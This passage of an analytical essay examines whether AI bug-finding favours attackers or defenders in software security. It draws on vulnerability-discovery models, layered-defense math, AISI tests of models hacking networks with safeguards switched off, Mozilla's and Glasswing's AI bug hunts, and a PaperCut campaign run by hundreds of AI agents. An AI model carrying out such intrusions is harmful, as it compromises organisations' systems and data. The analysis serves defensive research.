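Real programs keep changing. Suppose programmers add two bugs a month, and each side takes a month on average to find any given bug. The attacker finds half of the new bugs first and can use each one for a month, on average, before the defender finds it too. The attacker therefore has at least one usable bug about 63% of the time.

If both sides search ten times as fast, the attacker has a usable bug only about 10% of the time. The attacker still finds half of the new bugs first and gets a new usable one every month, but each now lasts about three days instead of a month. This helps a lot against an attacker who needs weeks to prepare, but not against one who can strike within the hour.

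The defender can avoid this race by searching each new version before releasing it. The attacker then gets only what the defender missed, as in the table. This is harder for open-source projects that develop their code in public, since attackers can start searching as soon as a programmer posts a change.

Fixing a bug also helps only the people who install the patch. On a machine that never gets patches, the attacker can use every bug they find, so the chance that they can use a given bug is 1 − e^(−λx), which keeps rising with their effort. A patch can even make these machines less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch fixed. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) call some vulnerabilities "immortal" because the vendor no longer updates the product. They also point out that attackers need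 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no public patch, only against targets that keep their software up to date.

The most worrying change to the illustration is to add a few bugs that are very hard to find. Suppose the program has five more bugs, each taking a thousand times as much effort to find as an ordinary one. The attacker's chance of having a usable bug falls to about 4.5% when λx is 8, then starts to rise again because the two sides have begun to find the hard bugs. It reaches 76% when λx is 693 and falls below 5% again only when λx is in the thousands.

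A program at the first low point would become easy to attack again if new tools made both attackers and defenders a hundred times more productive. Before that happened, its defenders might reasonably think the race was over, because years of searching had found nearly all its bugs. So a good record against human attackers may not last, even if defenders get the same new tools. Measures that remove a whole class of bugs, such as memory-safe languages, avoid this problem because nobody has to find the bugs one by one.

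### Are bugs sparse or dense?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who finds five bugs halves the attacker's prospects if there are ten bugs in total, but reduces them by only 0.05% if there are 10,000. Nobody can count the bugs in a large program directly, but how often two parties independently find the same bug gives a clue to the total.

RAND got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits spanning 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart report that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability became public, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Building a working exploit took a median of only 22 days after someone found the vulnerability.

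*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reported much higher rates. In a dataset of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the rate was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

Both results may be right, because people who collect exploits in secret look for different things than people who report bugs. Ablon and Bogart suggest this is one reason for their low figure. Automated testing, for example, often finds different vulnerabilities than reading the code by hand.

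Ablon and Bogart note that a low rediscovery rate could mean that there are so many vulnerabilities that two people seldom find the same one, that each is very hard to find, or both. A low rate therefore doesn't settle whether bugs are sparse or dense. When a patch removes a bug that an attacker was using, the attacker can soon replace it if bugs are dense and easy to find, but can't easily do so if they are sparse and hard to find.

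The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders do little to disarm attackers by finding bugs, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. RAND's figures support this for the period they cover. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his argument holds when investment is low, but not when it is high enough for defenders to find most of the bugs.

If defenders have a 5.7% chance of finding a given bug in a year, then λx is about 0.06 for a year's work. In the illustration, they would need to search roughly 12 times as hard to reach the peak at 0.69, and roughly 85 times as hard to reach 5, where the attacker's chance was 13%. If their chance is 15% to 20%, they would need to search about 3 to 4 times as hard to reach the peak and 22 to 31 times as hard to reach 5. These multiples are probably underestimates, since the bugs that somebody has already found tend to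 be easier to find than the rest.

No one could have hired 85 times as many expert bug-hunters in 2017, but running an AI model 85 times as much mostly takes money. If attackers increase their efforts at the same rate, though, both sides must first pass through the peak, the level of effort at which attackers do best. The defenders' best hope is to get past it before the attackers do.

A defender can also use overlap to estimate how many bugs are left, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. If two teams search independently and each finds 30 bugs, with 6 in common, then each team found a fifth of the other's bugs. Each has therefore probably found about a fifth of all the bugs, so the total is about 150. If 27 are in common, the total is only about 33. The estimate is too low if the teams work in similar ways, because they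 will then miss the same bugs. For example, two copies of the same AI model could find almost the same bugs and both miss many others.

### A hundred thousand intelligent attackers

If any remaining bug lets an attacker in, the defender has to remove nearly all of them. Layers of defense might make removing bugs less urgent. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* works out what happens to a layered system when AI greatly increases the number of attacks.

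Today's large-scale attacks mostly repeat themselves. A worm that fails against one up-to-date copy of a server will fail against all the others, and trying a million times doesn't help. Lohn assumes that AI agents will be creative enough to make every attempt different. Suppose that there are n layers, that each attempt gets past any given layer with probability p, and that the attackers make N attempts. The chance L that at least one attempt gets past every layer is:

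$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

Suppose each layer is weak and fails 43% of the time. Ten layers would keep the attackers' chance of success at about one in a thousand if they make five attempts. By the same formula, it would take 25 layers to hold that chance against a million attempts, and 41 against a trillion. Attackers have to increase their attempts exponentially to keep up with a steady increase in layers.

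Making the layers stronger also works, but the formula is just as sensitive to attackers getting better. If they could get past each layer 90% of the time, a million attempts would require 197 layers, and at 99% they would require more than 2,000. So layers are a very good defense against a huge number of attackers, but a much worse one against attackers who are individually much more capable. The exception is when one layer never fails (p is zero), because then it doesn't matter how weak the others are.

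Layers can also give defenders time to notice an attack. In this version, every layer eventually fails, and the outcome depends on how quickly defenders detect intruders compared with how quickly intruders break through. If both sides speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, though attackers can fit more attacks into the same period. If only the attackers speed up, each attack becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose there are 20 layers and breaking one takes as long, on average, as detecting an intruder. Doubling the attackers' speed then makes each attack about 22,000 times as likely to succeed. Defenders can respond by deliberately slowing things down, for example by limiting how fast anyone can copy files or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

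The formula for L assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. Lohn also considers attackers who remember how to get past every layer they have broken. If a layer takes 20 attempts to break the first time, such an attacker gets past it on the first try afterwards. With 15 such layers, an attacker needs about 285 failed attempts. If the defender detects 5% of attempts and repairs every layer after detecting an attacker, there is less than a 5% chance that any of a hundred thousand separate attackers succeeds. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts each layer takes or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly 1 in 100 million.

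Against attackers who learn, the exponential benefit of adding layers depends almost entirely on detection. If nobody is watching, the attacker makes the 285 attempts and gets in, and doubling the number of layers only doubles the number of attempts.

The other crucial assumption is that the layers fail independently. If a password check, a firewall and a malware scanner all run on the same operating system, one bug in its kernel might defeat all three. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds such a flaw. At least one of a million attempts will then almost certainly succeed, however many layers there are. Lohn acknowledges that some systems, such as web services that anyone can reach, may have few layers between the attacker and the target.

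Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, because defenders might be listening. That's plausible for rival criminals, but much less so for a hundred thousand AI agents working for the same person. But the model also leaves out a benefit for defenders. When they fix a flaw after one attack, they stop every other attacker who was relying on it.

### What a bigger computing budget buys an attacker

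All these models treat effort as a single number. With AI, this is nearly true, because an attacker can buy more effort by running the AI for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of longer runs.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described how AISI and the security company Irregular tested several models on hacking exercises. The models could use up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, far more than testers usually allow. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For around 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

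If this pattern holds, attackers need exponentially larger budgets to keep improving, but they start from a low price. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so an attacker willing to spend $10,000 could double that spending about ten times.

The pattern also reflects the mix of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the computing a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for it, or somewhat more slowly. A bigger budget therefore brings longer tasks within reach, and the success rate for the whole set rises gradually. For a single target, a defense that makes an attack take a skilled person ten times as long probably multiplies the computing an AI needs by at most about ten. Adding work in this way is a much weaker defense than lengthening a password, where each extra character multiplies the attacker's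 work by 62.

Newer models also benefit more from a large budget than older ones. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that limit from about 2 hours to about 14. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as an attacker can by testing whether an exploit runs.

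According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model may stop improving as its computing budget grows because the test setup keeps it from using the extra computing, rather than because it has reached its limit. So even if a model fails at an attack with ten times the usual budget, a defender can't conclude that the attack is impossible.

A better model can matter more than a bigger budget. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer ones broke in during every run they completed. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)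 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. In Lohn's terms, the detection rate was zero, so the attacker could try one layer after another without risk. The test is therefore strong evidence about unmonitored networks but much weaker evidence about networks with quick, reliable detection.

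The low price helps defenders too. The owner of a network like this one could run the same attack before anyone else did, see how the model got in, and close that route. At $50 a run, a hundred runs would cost $5,000, and the owner would have the advantage of knowing how the network is built. Whether that would be enough to secure the network depends on how many routes there are and how many the owner's model would miss.

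## What AI bug-finding has shown so far

Since early 2026, several large software companies have used AI to search their own code far more thoroughly than their staff could, and attackers have used AI to break in faster. The evidence covers less than a year, but it gives some idea of who gains when searching code becomes easy.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that let a group of large organizations use Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in their own software and in open-source software. The group included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public.

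*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these 13 organizations with 267 Chinese firms, many of which make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using any of its models.

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities normally receive a number in a worldwide list, which also gives the product, the date and often the finder. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. Two catalogs, one from a US government agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck, list the flaws that attackers have used.

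Vulnerability disclosures at the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to those at the Chinese firms from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. For each firm and month, Mosk took the logarithm of 1 plus the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in the firm's products. The average rose by 0.784 more at the Glasswing firms, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784). That is about 36 extra vulnerabilities a month for the average Glasswing firm, which had been disclosing 29.

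| Kind of vulnerability | Growth at Glasswing firms, relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2 times |
| High-impact | 2.5 times |
| Usable over a network without an account | 2.1 times |
| Memory-safety errors | 1.9 times |
| Errors that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 2.1 times |

Memory errors are the easiest kind for AI to find, because a crash confirms them, but the number of other errors rose at least as much. The median time between reserving a number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports.

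It's harder to say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese ones. China also has its own rules about disclosing flaws, although Mosk found no sign that these changed around the launch. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ before the Glasswing firms got early access in March, and a test using a made-up launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

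Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, and there the increase was only about 40%. Part of the difference is probably timing. This comparison has to stop in May, because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in June, and the effect was larger in later months. But the 26 firms could also use the best public American models, which the Chinese firms couldn't. The doubling may therefore reflect a general lead in AI tools as well as Mythos Preview in particular. (On the other hand, Anthropic gave access at the launch to more than 40 organizations it didn't name. If some of the 26 were among them, 40% is too low.)

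The most direct sign that the model mattered is the rise in flaws found by the firms' own staff. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 such vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 32 a month afterwards. However, reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers didn't have Mythos Preview, so something else must have helped them, perhaps the public models.

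More established outsiders shifted to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that, after the launch, someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Some of the drop may be the continuation of an earlier decline. If the shift is real, companies without the model also benefited a little, because human experts spent more time on their code.

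### Attackers used a smaller share of the flaws, but no fewer

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were already under attack when the firms published them.

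The Glasswing firms published about the same number of exploited flaws before and after the launch, roughly 6.5 a month that attackers used within three months. The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall without making anyone safer. If attackers use 6 flaws out of 400 one month and 6 out of 1,000 later, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.6%.

The additional flaws were therefore mostly ones that attackers weren't using. Attackers might have found them later, in which case the defenders found them first, or might never have bothered, in which case finding them achieved little, as Rescorla argued in 2005. If defenders are getting ahead, the number of flaws that attackers use before publication should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen by the autumn, but most of the exploits that attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch.

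The counts are also small. Mosk can rule out that attacks on the Glasswing firms doubled, but a smaller change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. In one comparison with Chinese firms, attackers exploited 59 flaws in Glasswing firms' products within three months but only 8 in Chinese products, partly because people tend to notice attacks on Chinese products much later. The fall relative to the Chinese firms was no longer statistically significant when measured over three months instead of one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

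Repairs kept up, at least for the flaws that became public. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. In those records, Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users still had a median delay of one day in shipping fixes.

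But nobody can measure repair times for flaws that are still secret. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed. The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, and at that rate disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months.

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of disclosures, but it wasn't updated from May until about September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Mosk's results answer part of the complaint because they come from public records of what the firms disclosed and don't depend on Anthropic's count. They don't show what happened to the rest of the 10,000.

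### Is Firefox running out of bugs?

If a program has a limited number of bugs and defenders are removing them, repeated searches should find fewer and less serious ones. Firefox is the best program to check for this pattern, because its maker, Mozilla, has published unusually detailed figures. A web browser is also a hard test of the defensibility hypothesis.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system that tells a model there is a bug in a certain part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The system then runs the test. Earlier AI bug reports had wasted developers' time because they sounded plausible but were often wrong, whereas a test that makes the browser misbehave is strong evidence of a real bug. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on its own file.

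Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, which took more than 100 people. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these, which were fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20. Automated testing had for years missed a bug that let a web page overflow a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

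Mozilla rates any bug with symptoms such as writing outside an object's memory as "high severity". It assumes that somebody could exploit the bug with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that Mozilla had a working attack. An attacker would usually need several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Any fixed program has a finite number of defects, but the figures so far don't support the prediction that defenders can find them all. According to the Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), an earlier search with the model Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. The next search found 12 times as many, and two thirds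 of those were high severity.

But Mozilla had a stronger model and had improved the system around it, so this wasn't a repeat of the same search. To see whether undiscovered bugs are running out, Mozilla could fix everything a model finds and then run the same model again with the same budget. It could also estimate the total number of bugs from the overlap between those found by two very different models. Mozilla reports neither test, and says only that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs".

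Even a falling count from one model wouldn't show that few bugs remain. If Mozilla had stopped after Opus 4.6, it would probably have left most of those 271 bugs for whoever got a stronger model first. A few weeks earlier, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, had warned that each new generation of models could turn up hundreds of new vulnerabilities in the same basic software (Otto 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). We would expect this under the model of software with a few very hard bugs. The defensibility hypothesis is about much more capable attackers, so defenders would need to see several stronger models in a row find almost nothing.

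The Glasswing firms' disclosures don't show a decline yet either. The gap between their disclosures and the Chinese firms' was generally wider in the later months than in the first two. But the Glasswing firms had so many unpublished flaws that they could have kept publishing at a high rate long after discoveries slowed.

The most encouraging result in Mozilla's account is that an earlier design change stopped the AI from using one way of escaping Firefox's sandbox. In earlier years, researchers had escaped several times by tampering with "prototypes", shared templates from which the browser's more privileged part builds its objects. Mozilla froze the templates so that nothing could change them, rather than fixing each case separately. In its logs from 2026, Mozilla saw the AI try to escape this way many times and fail.

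### Old kinds of bugs in new places

Jack Cable used to advise the US government on secure software and now runs Corridor, which sells security for AI coding. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) observes that almost all the vulnerabilities AI finds belong to familiar classes. The individual mistakes are new, but programmers have known about these classes for decades and, in most cases, have known how to prevent them.

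This matters for the hypothesis because defenders can rule out a whole class of bugs without finding each one. Freezing the templates did this, and the proofs for the 123 libraries do too. If a much more capable attacker mostly finds more bugs of known classes, defenders can prepare for that attacker today. The attacker-always-wins scenario is more plausible if more capable attackers keep finding new classes.

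Cable's observation is limited evidence. People have mostly asked AI to look for known kinds of bugs, and such a search will rarely turn up a new class. Anthropic's researchers, whom Mosk quotes, said they concentrated on memory corruption because it's relatively easy to confirm. New classes do appear from time to time, as Rowhammer and Spectre did, and the strongest models have been searching for less than a year.

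Some familiar classes of flaw, such as missing permission checks, are also hard to rule out. Cable says his customers increasingly struggle with such flaws, which depend on a company's own rules.

Experts disagree about whether AI is already finding bugs that people couldn't. Mozilla said it hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Stamos said of a flaw in the Linux kernel, "I'm not sure how a human could have found that". Both could be right about their own examples, and neither contradicts Cable, since a very ordinary kind of bug can be in a place where hardly anyone would think to look.

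### PHP: word got out before the fix

Finding a bug first doesn't help defenders much if attackers learn about it before a fix is ready. This happened in October 2026 to PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Malwarebytes, a security company quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), warned that attackers could use them to steal data, alter websites or keep hidden access to the server.

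PHP's developers scheduled the fixes for October 21 at 14:00 UTC. Tsai collected posts from that day, including rumors that exploits had leaked and advice to take websites offline until the fixes arrived. Amazon then found that one of its decoy systems had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes. That attacker may have heard about the flaws from a leak or found them independently.

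*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale break-in attempts started soon after the release, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Because attempts can fail, this doesn't show how many websites attackers took over.

Even people who wanted to install the fix at once had trouble. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version, and how to tell that it had arrived. Within days there was news of another serious PHP flaw, which wasn't getting an emergency patch, according to Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026).

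### PaperCut: 11 organizations in 26 seconds

The clearest example of attackers using AI is a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers by luring them to its sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. One attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed hundreds of AI agents. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents.

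| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes a security warning |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that organization's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The main campaign begins and reaches 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
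| September 2, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organizations that ran them, in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes.

The AI used flaws that were already known. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* notes that other attackers were already exploiting them when PaperCut issued emergency patches on August 27. The campaign is therefore evidence of how quickly attackers can use a known flaw, but it provides little evidence about who finds more new ones. In RAND's older data, the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. This attacker, starting from PaperCut's own warning and software, needed less than four hours.

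Customers who patched promptly may not have been safe either. By September 1, PaperCut had released a third version of its emergency patch, and Rapid7 warned in *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that anyone who had installed only the first or second wasn't fully protected.

Ordinary defenses limited the damage. The attacker gained full control of only 12 victims' networks, although GreyNoise thinks this was partly because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on the others. In at least one case, a Cloudflare firewall kept the attacker out. The agents also made mistakes, such as breaking into organizations in several of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

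### Who gets left behind

The organizations in the Glasswing program have large security teams and can often fix a serious flaw within days. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most organizations are nothing like this. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. A business could have followed a two-week policy and still been exposed to the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after the first patch.

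Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. In an invented example, breaking into a small company takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attacker loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the same company becomes a good target, even though its security is no worse. The PaperCut campaign fits this prediction, since nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational organizations. However, GreyNoise attributes that to who buys PaperCut.

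Murphy and Stone also criticize how people apply models of offense and defense. In models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, defenders do well once both sides spend enough, but this doesn't help a defender who doesn't respond. Companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack.

Some devices can't be patched at all. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points to internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial equipment, whose software is often poor and may have no security team. In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after a flaw was published. For the Glasswing firms' products, the median was the day of publication. Slow detection explains some of the longer delay, but attackers apparently still found many unpatched devices months later.

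Other software can be patched, but nobody has enough time to do it. Small groups of volunteers maintain many open-source libraries that much larger companies depend on. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that Glasswing had led to reports of 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, about 6%. This early figure has probably improved. But while a report sits unread for months, users remain vulnerable and word of the flaw has more time to get out.

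### Two forecasts

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Bruce Schneier expects the next few years to be more dangerous, but thinks defenders will have the advantage after that. He thinks attackers will gain at first because many systems won't get patches, and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the long run, he expects AI to search for and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software. Each fix is permanent, so the 271 bugs in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers". AI should also get better at writing code without flaws.

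Schneier is less sure of this than the conclusion suggests. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists several unknowns, including how well AI will write secure code, whether it can produce reliable patches as easily as it finds flaws, and how common the subtle flaws are. Schneier expects new software to favor the defender, and attackers to concentrate on old software that nobody can reliably fix.

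In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) is more pessimistic. He writes that the situation favors attackers and "may continue to do so for some time", despite some progress in using AI for defense. He points out that AI is already very effective at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that companies can't keep these abilities from skilled attackers, who can run open models without any safeguards. The PaperCut attacker's use of a DeepSeek model is an example. Rescorla adds that nobody knows how to fully secure AI agents themselves, so organizations that adopt them acquire a new weakness.

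The two forecasts are compatible, since Schneier also expects attackers to do well for a while. Stamos put that period at two to three years or more, and Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, at one or two. Both work for companies that sell protection against AI attacks. The main uncertainty is how long fixes take to reach the systems people use. Progress in AI will shorten some of that delay, but getting a patch a week sooner won't much help a factory that can't stop its machines to install it.

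Neither forecast settles the defensibility hypothesis. Schneier predicts that defenders with AI will beat attackers with AI, but that could happen even if a much more capable attacker could still break everything. Rescorla's forecast is mainly about the software and habits people have now, so it could be right even if far more secure software is possible.

In March, Stamos told Otto that perhaps no code people have written in memory-unsafe languages without formal methods is secure against a superintelligent bug-finder. If so, Stamos said, people would have to rebuild the basic software that everyone relies on, "and nobody is doing that". Seven months later, Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs for parts of 123 libraries.

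## What people can do to raise security, and what it costs

Writing new code in memory-safe languages is a cheaper way to raise security than rebuilding the world's basic software. Since about 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, have written more and more of their new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. Google has done this for long enough to measure the results.

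### Safer new code in Android

These figures cover the flaws in Android's regular security bulletins:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The first two counts come from Google (2022). Google (2024) projected the third from the 27 flaws published by September. The count rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws of all kinds, but the share kept falling. The newest figure is from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

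Memory errors' share of Android's flaws fell partly because other flaws became more common. The counts and shares imply about 70 other flaws in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. But the number of memory errors also fell, by 84% in five years. These are the most dangerous kind of flaw. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's flaws but 89% of those that attackers could exploit remotely.

Google also improved its testing and hardened its C and C++ code over the same period, so the new languages may not be the only cause of the drop. The company points out that other projects adopted similar tools without a comparable drop.

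The best evidence comes from comparing the languages directly. Developers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One bug is a small sample, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code. But even if that code contains another 20, the rate would still be more than 200 times lower.

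### Why old code was not the main problem

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*, over 70% of the platform's code was memory-unsafe, and rewriting all of it wasn't feasible. Google found that it didn't have to, because most vulnerabilities were in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If a flaw survives for τ years on average, and flaws disappear at a steady rate, the fraction left after t years is:

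$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

In Android and Chrome's open-source base, τ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code should have about 7.4 (e²) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Using vulnerability lifetimes from a broader study of open-source software, Google gets a factor of 3.4.

Google also simulated a program that doubles in size every six years while its developers take ten years to switch languages. By the end of the simulation, the number of memory-safety flaws has dropped sharply, even though the program contains more unsafe code than at the start. This happens because developers add new unsafe code more and more slowly, while the existing code keeps getting older.

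This is good news for defending against the attackers Android has faced so far, but it may not hold against much more capable ones. Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it, so the formula leaves out undiscovered flaws. If many more old bugs remain like those AI found in Firefox and FreeBSD, old code could become the main problem again.

Android's latest patch totals are inconclusive. Google patched 25 flaws in October (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and more than 200 in November (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The November total alone is higher than the roughly 150 flaws implied for all of 2024, but it includes flaws of every kind, and monthly totals vary a lot.

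### Are defenders gaining across the internet?

Google controls Android's code and employs expert security staff. In an article for Aspen Digital, Jason Healey, a cybersecurity researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues looked for signs of progress across the whole internet. They conclude that defenders may finally be gaining on attackers, especially in software security.

| Indicator | Before | After | Their reading |
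|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned applications without an obvious major flaw | under 25% (2010) | over 50% | Better |
| Time to fix the most serious flaws found by hired hackers | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) | Better |
| Age of newly disclosed flaws when attackers exploit them | 63 days (2018) | 5 days (2023) | Better |
| Zero-days that attackers use each year | about 30 (up to 2020) | about 85 | Better |
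| Applications with known flaws left open for over a year | 42% | 49% | Worse |

Healey and colleagues count the third and fourth rows as progress. They reason that attackers would rather reuse old, cheap exploits for years, so they must be turning to fresh ones because the old ones no longer work. That could be right, but the numbers would look the same if attackers had become faster and more skilled.

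The average vulnerability's predicted chance of being exploited has also reportedly fallen by nearly a third. But this average would fall if people published many more minor flaws, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit is more informative, and it has been flat or falling, depending on who is counting.

Much of the data comes from companies that sell security testing, such as Veracode and Cobalt. Their customers care enough about security to pay for testing, so they probably do better than most organizations. The first two rows are still good evidence that those customers have improved, because the data from earlier years also comes from paying customers.

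The clearest bad sign is the growing backlog of known flaws. Companies are fixing flaws slightly faster than before, but new ones accumulate even faster, partly because engineers spend their time on new features. AI-written code could make this worse. When Veracode tested 100 language models, they introduced a vulnerability in 45% of the coding tasks. The reasoning models of late 2025 did better, at 30%, and today's models may have improved further.

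Healey and colleagues would like governments and companies to set targets, such as cutting the proportion of software with critical flaws from about 50% to 25% in five years and 5% in ten. These would be useful for measuring adoption but much less useful for measuring the maximum achievable security, since a program can pass every scan and still be compromised by a better attacker.

### A dollar a line

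If old code turns out to be dangerous, people may have to rewrite it. Wallach (2026), from the Pentagon's DARPA, considers a full rewrite of old C software too expensive today and cites an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, or $1 trillion per billion lines.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for a new nonprofit to use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. This would cost $100 million over five years, or about a dollar a line. The nonprofit would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and good tests, such as those that read files or network messages. It would also help maintainers and users switch to the Rust versions.

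IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that memory errors account for 70% of vulnerabilities, that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them at an average cost of $4.8 million. A vulnerability then costs $27,000 on average:

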